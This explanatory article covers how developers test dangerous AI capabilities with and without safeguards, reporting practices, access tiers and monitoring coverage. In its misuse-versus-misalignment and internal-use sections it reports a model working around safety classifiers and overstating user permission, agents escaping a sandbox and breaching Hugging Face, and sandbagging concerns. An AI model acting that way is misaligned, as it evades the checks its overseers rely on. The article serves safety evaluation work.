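# Evaluating dangerous AI capabilities under the safeguards a deployment will have

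## What does a dangerous-capability test measure, and what do safeguards add?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do in a dangerous domain when evaluators try to get its best performance. The usual domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cybersecurity, and the automation of AI research. Developers run these tests before they release a model and use the results to help decide how much protection the release needs.

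The model the public uses differs from the one tested. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, other programs screen its inputs and outputs, and some capabilities are available only to customers who have verified their identity. A test score describes only the model, but the harm a release can cause also depends on the developer's safeguards and the state of the outside world.

### Getting the best out of a model

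The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its report *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes three common test designs. The one that needs the fewest resources compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the developer already considers safe enough. A bottleneck assessment tests whether the model can supply one skill that experts believe holds attackers back, such as practical laboratory work. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a safe imitation of a harmful project, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates is an estimate of uplift, which is how much access to the model increases a person's chance of causing harm.

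Evaluators try to get a model's best performance because a low score may result from a poor prompt, a missing tool, a refusal or deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). Someone who wants to do harm would also keep trying after a bad answer. Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and training to bring out a model's best performance. Even light elicitation can raise a score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports results on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known software flaws into working attacks. The model reached an average of 11.80 of 16 milestones without prompts to continue, and 12.61 when the test software prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

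How much effort testers should put into eliciting a model's capabilities is a matter of judgment. The Frontier Model Forum advises basing it on what realistic adversaries could do with their resources, plus some margin, because outsiders often find better techniques in the months after a release.

Refusals are the most awkward obstacle to measuring capability, because a model that declines to answer a virology question gets the same zero as one that does not know the answer. Evaluators therefore often use a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request. Anthropic used one for its expert testing, its uplift trials and several automated biology tests, because refusals could lower the scores on all of these. The helpful-only model was an imperfect substitute for the released version. It was an earlier snapshot and still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects that it may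 be more prone to proposing over-optimistic plans.

High scores also need careful interpretation. On a test of practical virology knowledge, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Yet the biology experts who worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios gave its help a median rating of 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. The Frontier Model Forum points out that benchmarks isolate tasks and leave out obstacles such as restricted access to hazardous materials. Benchmarks can also leave out technical defences. For example, one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests uses the part of the Firefox browser that runs web code, but omits the sandbox (a sealed-off environment) that surrounds it on a real computer. Success on that test is evidence of skill,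 but weaker evidence that an attack on a real browser would work.

### What a request meets on its way through

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the risk from a given capability. A safeguard is a mitigation that the developer builds into the model or its service. Developers combine several safeguards because each has known gaps. They apply to a request in roughly the following order.

Many skills are dual-use. The ability to find software flaws helps attackers exploit them and, as the Frontier Model Forum notes in its work on cyber risk, helps defenders repair them. Developers often can't tell from text alone whether an attacker or a defender is asking, so some verify the user's identity. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, which covers defensive work, and must have a government photo ID ready. Organizations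 can apply for a tier that covers authorized penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) and allows up to 75 approved users. A further tier, for testing power grids and similar systems, allows up to 25, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Every tier prohibits some activities, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

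The next safeguard is the input classifier, a smaller AI system that scores a request for signs of harm before the user gets any answer. Fable 5.1's defence against cyber misuse has two stages. Anthropic first runs a probe on all traffic. The probe is a classifier that uses very little compute and reads the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing text. Anything the probe flags as cyber-related goes to a separate language model, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked.

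Deciding which requests to block is as much a policy choice as a technical one. For the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, and meant to block the first two kinds. It also blocked a large share of the low-risk dual-use requests and some benign ones as a "safety margin". A wider margin blocks more harmful requests, but also more requests from honest customers. Fable 5.1 kept the same general design but lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

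The model itself may then refuse. Developers train models to do this by using examples of good refusals and rewarding answers that people, or other AI systems, prefer. Progress can be quick. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards. Refusal training changes how a model responds to a request but leaves the underlying ability in place, as the Frontier Model Forum stresses in its report on mitigations.

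If the model does answer, an output classifier can check the text as the model writes it and cut it off midway. A single classifier may read the question and the unfinished answer together, so the checks are not always separate steps.

All of these checks examine a single exchange or conversation, while account monitoring looks for patterns that only appear over weeks. OpenAI gives its monitoring systems a wider view of accounts it considers high-risk, and the model applies a stricter refusal standard to them. Such monitoring needs records, so Anthropic generally requires members of its program to let it retain their data, though some organizations are exempt. Retaining data reduces privacy.

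How a developer responds to a detection depends on how serious it is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may withhold one reply, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in extreme cases, inform the police. It can also ban the account or narrow its access. These responses can't take back what the person has already obtained, but they limit what they can get next.

Finally, developers fix the weaknesses that people find, and some pay outsiders to look for them. Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5 in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* states that a new classifier then blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is Anthropic's own and covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the safeguards block techniques that nobody has reported.

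Some mitigations lie outside the AI system. If software makers patch their products faster, a model's skill at finding flaws is less useful to an attacker. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and cities can monitor their wastewater for new pathogens. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of work societal readiness and includes it because it still protects people after a bad actor has obtained the capability. AI developers can support these measures but do not control them.

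### Three questions about one danger

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. Estimating it requires answering three separate questions: can the model do the harmful thing, will the deployed system prevent it, and how much harm would result if it happened?

Capability evaluations test only whether a model can perform a dangerous task. Under many developers' policies, a sufficiently worrying result means the model has reached a capability threshold, a level of capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards. Safeguard evaluations test how well the deployed system's safeguards withstand people trying to obtain harmful help. According to Shah and colleagues, capability tests assess whether mitigations are necessary, and red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, assesses whether they are sufficient.

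The amount of harm can change even when the model and its safeguards stay the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been very serious. The same jailbreak today would give an attacker nothing, because every security scanner detects the flaw. The Amazon report is a milder example. Anthropic found that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. A safeguard had failed, but the failure seems to have added little to what an attacker could already get elsewhere.

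### One request, three results

A harmless example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a developer treated folding one difficult paper crane as a dangerous skill. Its newest model can explain perfectly how to fold it, while the previous model always gets the wings wrong. Someone asks for complete instructions.

An evaluator gives the request to a helpful-only version of the newest model, one trained to answer everything, with no identity check or classifier in place. The model writes out the steps, the evaluator follows them, and the crane stands up.

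An ordinary user sends the same words to the public chat service. A classifier flags the subject, and the service notifies the user and sends the request to the previous model, which produces a crane with bad wings. The newest model is unchanged, but it did not write the answer.

A paper-folding teacher has shown her passport and described her classes, and the developer has approved her account. The classifier applies looser rules to her requests, the newest model replies, and the crane stands up again. This time the service keeps a record, and the developer can withdraw her access if her later requests go beyond what it approved.

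Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a real case close to this one. They have identical weights, the numbers set by training that define a model. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone and Mythos to vetted users, and on most interfaces it passes Fable's flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had introduced this arrangement with the previous pair of models. With safeguards off, the 5.1 model produced a complete working exploit in 222 of 410 runs of ExploitBench. A member of the public who gave Fable the same tasks would in effect be testing Opus 4.8.

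Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift in cyber tasks beyond what Opus 4.8 gives. That seems right for a user who asks openly, since the classifiers fired consistently across all the capability tests. But a determined attacker would disguise the purpose of their requests, and the tests did not include such attempts. Anthropic calls a jailbreak of these safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible, so its conclusion depends on how well the classifiers resist one.

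Each of these routes is a deployment configuration, a way of reaching a model with its own users, tools and safeguards. A published score means little unless the reader knows which configuration produced it, and the labels do not always make this clear. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards and in another as having none. OpenAI notes that its charts of Astra's cyber skill reflect Daybreak Blue, its access program for defensive security work, and not the default product.

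### Misuse, and a model that oversteps

Danger can come from the model as well as from a person using it. An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, may do something that nobody authorized. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two cases by who has the bad intent. In misuse, the user instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. OpenAI makes the same distinction for Astra and requires safeguards against both.

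Intent is a high bar, and a model's unauthorized actions matter even without it. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had allowed. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

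The distinction matters because the safeguards differ. Checking a customer's passport does not stop an agent from overstepping while it works for an honest customer. Developers can reduce that risk by training the model to stay within its instructions, confining it to a sandbox, requiring a person's approval for risky steps, and monitoring its reasoning and actions as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. If the monitor flags an action in ChatGPT, the user may have to review it before the task continues. When a program calls the model directly, a flagged action stops the task.

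Misuse by the public begins when the public gets access, but a model can take unauthorized actions inside the developer's own systems while it is still in training. The helpful-only model is also less useful for testing unauthorized action than for testing misuse. Evaluators remove the refusals in misuse tests because an attacker might get past them. For unauthorized action, the model's trained restraint is a large part of what they want to measure, and a version without it may behave quite differently from the one people will use. The two dangers can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help it copy itself out of the developer's control.

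## Why test a model both with and without its safeguards?

Evaluators run a pre-mitigation test with the developer's safeguards off and a post-mitigation test with them on. Both tests take staff time, which is scarce in the weeks before a release, so it is fair to ask whether one would be enough. Some early advice focused on the pre-mitigation test. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, recommended in *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* (2024) that developers test a helpful-only model with no filters running.

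### What each test misses

A capability score is the same for every deployment of a model, so it can't show whether Anthropic's Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 is riskier to offer to a stranger. It also overstates the danger of a deployment whose safeguards work. If a developer judged risk by capability alone, better classifiers wouldn't lower its estimate.

A refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who gets past its refusals. Suppose two chat services each refuse 99 of 100 dangerous chemistry questions. One uses a model that is worse at chemistry than a student, and the other uses a model that is better than most professionals. Their refusal rates are the same, but someone who got past the refusals would get very little dangerous help from the first service and a great deal from the second.

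A jailbreak can defeat a model's safeguards, and so can theft of its weights. Shah and colleagues note that anyone who holds the weights can easily remove current safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. They conclude that an upper estimate of risk must come from a model whose capabilities no mitigation is suppressing. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the developer usually can't take the release back, so for these models the result without safeguards should count most.

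A low score on the finished product may reflect its safeguards rather than a lack of capability, and testers may not have tried hard to bypass those safeguards. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, partly because readers often can't tell why a score is low. They count publishing only safeguards-on results as selective disclosure, since the model then looks less dangerous than it may be once someone finds a jailbreak.

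Outside evaluators who can only use the public product face the same difficulty. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide how capable a model is. Limits on requests may also keep evaluators from collecting enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

### Four combinations and the decisions they support

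In a March 2025 position paper, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Dillon Bowen, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues argued for publishing results both with and without safeguards. A shorter summary, *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, followed in July. Their argument uses two measurements: the model's capability and its compliance, meaning the share of dangerous requests that the finished product answers. Each can be high or low, giving four combinations.

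| Capability | Compliance | Decision the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Wide access may be acceptable |
| Low | High | Little danger now, but the safeguards need repair before a more capable version relies on them |
| High | Low | Release through a service the developer controls, with the weights kept secure |
| High | High | Strengthen the safeguards first |

Either test alone would fail to distinguish some rows that call for different decisions. A developer that measured only capability could not tell the third row from the fourth, and might hold back a product that is safe to offer. A developer that measured only compliance could not tell the first row from the third. That mistake seems worse, because the developer might then publish the weights of a model that is safe only while the developer runs it.

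The second row is easy to neglect because nothing bad happens while the model is weak. Bowen and colleagues warn that a model may appear safe only because it can't do harm, in which case its safeguards may not be good enough for a more advanced version.

### A trial on four models

Bowen and colleagues tried their scheme on OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so as a substitute for the pre-mitigation test they used about 400 multiple-choice questions from WMDP-Chem, a set that covers potentially dangerous chemistry in terms mild enough not to set off safety filters. They also turned questions from the set into 39 open-ended requests of the kind someone building a chemical weapon might send, and counted how often each model complied.

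On the multiple-choice questions, o1 and GPT-4o scored 70–75%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about 50% of the open-ended requests, and the other three with 10–15%. The researchers counted accuracy above 60% and compliance above 20% as high. GPT-4o was high on both, so they concluded that OpenAI had to strengthen its safeguards. They judged o1 safe to offer through a controlled service as long as OpenAI protected the weights, and thought Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access.

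o1 and GPT-4o scored about the same on the multiple-choice test, and only the compliance test separated them. But the compliance test alone would have grouped o1 with Claude and Gemini and hidden the greater need to protect o1's weights.

The verdicts depend heavily on the accuracy threshold. If the acceptable accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, all four models count as low in capability. GPT-4o moves from the fourth row to the second, so its weak safeguards become a problem for its successor, and o1 joins Claude and Gemini as a candidate for wide access. Bowen and colleagues call both of their thresholds arbitrary and say that the exercise is not a formal safety evaluation. A developer that wanted to use the scheme would first have to work out how much chemistry knowledge is dangerous, which is much harder than applying the scheme.

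The compliance figures are also rough. If the 39 requests were a random sample of what an attacker might ask, GPT-4o's true compliance rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 65%, still well above the 20% line. But a model that complied with six of the 39, or about 15%, could have a true rate of nearly 30%, so the trial is too small to confirm that the other three models are below the line. The capability test was also limited, since picking the right answer from a list is easier than guiding someone through a project. All four models date from 2024 and their developers have since replaced them, so the rankings are out of date.

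### What developers were publishing

Bowen and colleagues also checked what six companies had published about their models. Only OpenAI had reported both kinds of test, and only for o1. It had not yet published a full safety report on o3, the model behind its Deep Research tool. Anthropic reported capability results for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but did not define the term, and it reported no post-mitigation results. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 contained only post-mitigation results.

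The companies that release open weights published less. Meta said it had detected no meaningful uplift from Llama 3.1. Alibaba gave basic post-mitigation results for Qwen-2.5, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Pre-mitigation results matter most for these developers, because users can strip the safeguards from their models.

The STREAM standard, published that August, asks developers to state which mitigations were active during each test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the reports. No report met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation. Without that account, readers can't judge how close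 a pre-mitigation score comes to the model's best performance.

### One test for need, another for sufficiency

Google DeepMind uses capability tests to determine whether a model needs mitigations, and red teaming to determine whether those mitigations are sufficient, but Shah and colleagues treat the two as one method used twice. Testers try to misuse the model, without causing real harm, and see how far they get. They first do this with no mitigations in place, to measure the model's capability. If the model turns out to be capable of severe harm, the developer adds safeguards and the testers try again.

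Results with and without safeguards support different kinds of safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. An inability case is the argument that the model can't do the harmful thing, and it rests on the capability tests. A control case is the argument that, although the model can do it, the safeguards will stop people from using the ability.

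The second claim is harder to support, because real attackers may try much harder than the testers did. Shah and colleagues therefore give the red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a version with looser settings. They also prefer testers who did not help build the defences and so don't share the builders' blind spots. Even then, they say, red teaming currently measures how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, and researchers still have to work out how that relates to overall risk.

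Shah and colleagues extend the same division to harm that the model initiates. An inability case is an argument that the system could not cause severe harm even if it tried. Once that argument no longer holds, a red team can prompt or fine-tune the model to attempt a harmless stand-in for the damage, and measure how often it gets past monitoring and other defences. The test deliberately removes the model's own restraint, so the result reflects only the defences around it.

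Developers sometimes add safeguards before capability tests have given a clear answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI activated extra safeguards for GPT-5-Thinking and ChatGPT Agent as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the models had reached its High capability level. Google DeepMind added mitigations to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after the model set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk. A developer in this position can no longer argue that the model lacks the dangerous capability, so its safety argument depends on how well it has tested the safeguards.

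### Objections to testing both versions

In principle, one sound safety case is enough. A developer could show either that its model can't help anyone build a weapon, even if it doesn't refuse, or that its safeguards always hold, whatever the model could do without them. DeepMind's sequence lets a developer stop after the first test.

A developer can't easily tell whether a safety case is sound. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart, in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), consider it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to draw out the model's full capabilities. An inability case could therefore be wrong without anyone noticing. A new jailbreak can invalidate a control case, and the developer then needs to know immediately how much dangerous capability has been exposed. A light test of the safeguards is probably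 enough for a model far below any danger threshold, but a model close to a threshold needs full testing both with and without its safeguards.

Security is a more concrete worry, because a helpful-only model is dangerous. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses one for help with a cyberattack. Barnett and Thiergart add that if a safety case relies on evaluators having access that attackers lack, preventing theft or leakage of the weights becomes critical.

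Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can let evaluators query a model without sharing its weights. Developers can also issue accounts that expire, log what each person does and screen the people involved. The researchers judge that these measures, many of them routine in other industries, can probably contain the risk, though they take staff time.

A helpful-only copy of a model makes theft only somewhat worse, because a thief who stole the released version could remove its refusals by fine-tuning. The copy adds more risk from insiders and evaluators, who can question it without stealing anything. That risk is a good reason to limit who can use the copy, but a weak reason never to build it.

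Others doubt that a model's score without safeguards means much, because testers can only establish a lower bound on capability. For example, Shah and colleagues cite work from 2024 that improved results on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times, using techniques such as giving the model tools and having it reason step by step.

The format of a test can also hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on a virology test, the same as the older o1. Reed and colleagues explain that OpenAI had used an easier version with a single correct choice per question. When the test's makers ran the harder version, which requires selecting every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

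A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers current tests for covert capabilities weak because models probably recognize that they are being tested and could plausibly underperform on purpose. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accused the main developers of failing to draw out their models' full capabilities and of sharing too little for outsiders to judge how badly. It also noted that outside evaluations sometimes suggest stronger capabilities than the companies' own evaluations do.

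A capability test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. A high score is still useful, since a model that passes a demanding test has the skill. A low score is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the skill, which is a reason to test the safeguards too. But safeguard tests have a similar weakness, because a red team that finds no jailbreak may have been too small or looked in the wrong places. Both tests tend to make a system look safer than it is, so a developer can't use one to correct the other and needs a margin of safety on each.

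If safeguards count in a risk assessment, a developer can admit that its model is dangerous and then argue from weak evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. xAI, which makes the Grok models, arguably did this in August 2025, when it published a risk management framework that accepted the risk of misuse if a model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests (xAI, 2025).

Stein-Perlman points out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that xAI did not specify whether the limit applied with or without jailbreaks. The average can also mislead, because a user who finds one jailbreak that always works can use it every time. xAI considered Grok 4 strong in biology and chemistry, so its case for release rested on the safeguards. It reported that Grok 4 answered 0% or 1% of harmful requests even when testers tried jailbreaks, although the rate was 14% on AgentHarm, another test.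 About a week after xAI published these figures, according to Stein-Perlman, the model still complied with a direct request for instructions for making a nerve agent, though it later refused. xAI had not mentioned any red teaming of the safeguards.

Testing the model without its safeguards would not have improved this assessment, because xAI already accepted that the model was capable. The assessment needed a serious attempt to break the safeguards. Under its newer framework, which took effect in June, xAI (2026) judges residual risk partly by whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it mentions red teaming by human experts as supporting evidence. The framework's section on accepting risk gives no numerical answer rate. That removes a misleading number but leaves outsiders with less to check.

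The objection is strongest when the developer alone runs the safeguard tests and judges the results. Outsiders have limited influence even when they find something. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that developers listen to such findings but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't promise to act. Adam Gleave, who co-wrote it and also worked with Bowen, leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Bowen and colleagues want government AI institutes to have access to pre-mitigation models under strict security, so that someone other than the developer can measure the capabilities that the safeguards suppress.

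## Which safeguards should an evaluation assume?

An evaluator who tests a model with its safeguards on must first choose a mitigation level, meaning which safeguards to assume, how strong they are and how much of the model's use they cover. The easiest option is to copy the safeguards of the developer's main product, but people also reach models through other companies' software, cloud providers and special access programs, where the safeguards may differ.

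To assume a realistic level of safeguards, an evaluator therefore starts by listing every deployment configuration. For each one, the evaluator records which safeguards run, what share of traffic they check, who is exempt, and how quickly someone responds to an alert. The table shows an example of such a list, with the numbers left blank.

| Route to the model | Safeguards to expect | Likely gap | Who responds to an alert |
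|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer product | Refusals, classifiers, account monitoring | A banned user opens a new account | The developer |
| API, which lets other companies' software call the model | Refusals, classifiers, some account monitoring | The developer may not know the end user or keep records | The developer and its customer |
| Partner cloud | Depends on the contract | Settings may differ from the developer's own service | Sometimes the cloud provider |
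| Fine-tuning service | Screening of customers and their training data | Training weakens refusals | The developer |
| Vetted-user program | Identity checks, logging, looser refusals | Someone misuses or takes over an approved account | The developer and the approved organization |
| Internal use | Sandboxes, monitoring, the model's own restraint | Research systems lack the public product's safeguards | The developer's staff |
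| Stolen or published weights | Only those trained into the model | Anyone with the weights can remove them | Nobody |

### Coverage and exemptions

A customer can be exempt from one safeguard and still be subject to the others. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes terms under which the company doesn't store an eligible API customer's prompts or the model's replies, apart from a narrow legal exception. Staff can't review this content. Automated checks still run, but they judge each interaction on its own. OpenAI's API documentation describes a second option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which also keeps nearly all customer content out of the company's abuse-monitoring logs.

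For these customers, an evaluator can assume refusals and classifiers but not a reviewer who reads back through a month of suspicious requests. Their share of traffic also matters, and OpenAI's post does not give it. Retention rules also differ between developers. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic required business customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data retention, a rule that Anthropic has since relaxed for some companies.

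When a model is offered through a partner's cloud, its safeguards can depend on the partner too. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, where authorized Microsoft employees review some of the content that automated systems flag. The speed of that review depends on Microsoft's staffing. Access settings can also differ between services. On its own API, OpenAI lets approved security customers choose their level of access with a setting in each request, while on Amazon's cloud it offers the levels as separately named models. A test on one service is weak evidence about the other until someone has compared the two.

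A fine-tuning service lets customers train a model further while the developer keeps the weights. The Forum suggests that developers screen the customers and the training data, and compare the model's safety before and after. Bowen and colleagues, in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, cite several studies in which researchers easily got past such screening. When they wrote in early 2025, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restriction on the training data. Bowen and colleagues think a developer should have highly reliable safeguards before it offers fine-tuning of a dangerous model. At the least, an evaluator should test a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning may change how often the model refuses.

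Evaluations can easily leave out internal use because the users are the developer's own staff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking an internal cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later tested the safeguards its public products had at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had good enough safeguards but was not using them in the internal test.

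Internal coverage has grown since then, but the published descriptions don't all claim full coverage. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reported in October that OpenAI monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) that involves models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also reported that OpenAI monitors all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and "most workloads" for a broader group of models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company monitors frontier models in "most" internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

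An evaluator would need to know what "most" leaves out. One reason to leave something out is the extra computing power that monitoring takes, which Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) put at about 20% of the use that OpenAI monitors. The stakes are also higher inside the company. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, OpenAI's employees can give models access to the company's code, workplace chat and internal infrastructure.

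### How fast people respond

An alert does little to stop an hour-long task if staff read it the next morning. In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI aims for its internal monitoring system to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, OpenAI wants staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Even if everyone meets these targets, a model could keep acting for about an hour after the system detects the concern.

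OpenAI did better in one real case in September, when a model found a way onto the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune reported that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. IT之家 adds that OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an order. An evaluator needs the total time from breach to shutdown, which also includes the time the reviewer takes to decide.

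All of these figures come from OpenAI and concern its internal research. They don't show how quickly the company would respond to an alert about a customer, because staff may then have less information and more reason to avoid interrupting honest work. An evaluation should not assume that a response time measured on one route applies to another.

### Evidence for each entry

A developer's policy describes the safeguards the developer intends to use. Configuration records are better evidence because they show which safeguards were on for a given route on a given date. Traffic logs can then show whether those safeguards checked the requests. For example, a classifier might be on for every customer but miss some traffic because it times out when the service is busy. An evaluator with only the configuration record would report 100% coverage, while the logs might show 96%.

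Response times depend on staff schedules. If two people handle alerts during office hours, an evaluator shouldn't assume a 30-minute response on a Sunday night. Auditors can check the records against the running system, and they can send harmless test alerts to see how long people take to respond. Past incidents test the whole process under real conditions, but they are a biased sample because they leave out the incidents that nobody detected.

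The evaluator should also separate safeguards in force from safeguards the developer has promised. In August 2026, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to find patterns of misuse across a zero-retention customer's requests without letting staff read them. Early customers were testing it, and OpenAI planned to begin a wider rollout in September. An evaluation that August should not have counted the system for customers outside the trial. By November, OpenAI was telling some zero-retention customers to check that the system was set up, on the help page for Daybreak, its access program for security work. An evaluator could then count it for those customers after confirming that it was running.

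Developers also promise to loosen safeguards. In September, OpenAI expected to extend advanced security work with Astra to Daybreak Blue, the program's lower tier, after a small group of testers had tried it. In November, Astra still had the standard safeguards for members of that tier. An evaluation of current risk should use those standard safeguards, but the developer would be wise to test the looser ones before switching anyone to them.

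### Why the average route is the wrong one

Suppose a developer offers a model through two routes. On the default route, which carries 97% of traffic, harmful requests succeed 1% of the time. The other 3% of traffic uses a route that is exempt from some safeguards, and there harmful requests succeed 40% of the time. If harmful requests followed the same split as all traffic, the average success rate would be

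0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 40% = 2.17%, or about 2.2%.

The average is less reassuring than it looks because almost all the traffic comes from honest people who chose a route for their own reasons. Someone who wants to cause harm will look for the weakest route they can enter. If they have a one-in-ten chance of getting into the exempt route, their chance of succeeding through it is 0.1 × 40% = 4%, which is four times their chance on the default route and almost twice the average.

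Relying on the average can also lead a developer to choose the wrong fix. Moving two-thirds of the exempt customers back to the default route would lower the average to about 1.4%, but the attacker's chance would stay at 4% unless the move also made the exempt route harder to enter. Stricter identity checks that cut the chance of entry to one in twenty would halve the attacker's chance to 2% without changing the average.

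These figures are for a single request. If each try is independent, three tries raise the attacker's chance to about 8% through the exempt route and 3% through the default. With a hundred tries, the chance is 63% through the default route but only 10% through the exempt one, because the attacker must still get into the exempt route first. The default route is then weaker, unless the developer notices the attempts and bans the account. To identify the weakest route, an evaluator needs to know how many tries each route allows as well as its success rate.

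Real entry rates are hard to estimate, but a developer could look at how often it rejects applications, how often attackers take over approved accounts, and whether hired testers can get approval under a false identity. Even a rough estimate is more useful than the traffic average, because the route an attacker would choose matters more than the one most customers use.

### Vetted users and looser safeguards

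OpenAI's Daybreak is an example of a developer deliberately loosening its safeguards for some users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many cyber defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI responded by verifying defenders' identities and then letting its models refuse them less. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* quotes the company as saying that models with reduced safeguards "carry risks beyond standard model usage", from both misuse and misalignment.

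As of November 2026, OpenAI lists these levels of access:

| Access | General models | Specialized cyber models |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard safeguards | None |
| Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but standard safeguards on Astra and GPT-6.2 | None |
| Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals, including on Astra and GPT-6.2 | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

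Individuals can apply only for the Blue level. They need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over the account. The Red level is for approved businesses, with a few exceptions, and covers work such as penetration testing. Some safeguards still apply at both levels, and OpenAI's terms limit the work to systems the customer owns or has permission to test.

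Two requests from the same approved customer could get different safeguards if the customer's software uses different models or settings. In Codex, an approved user gets the standard safeguards until they switch Daybreak on. On the API, the default depends on the model. From GPT-6.1 Terra onward, a request that doesn't specify a level gets standard refusals, whereas for earlier models it got the highest level the customer had. An evaluator therefore has to record the mitigation level for each request, not just whether the customer is approved.

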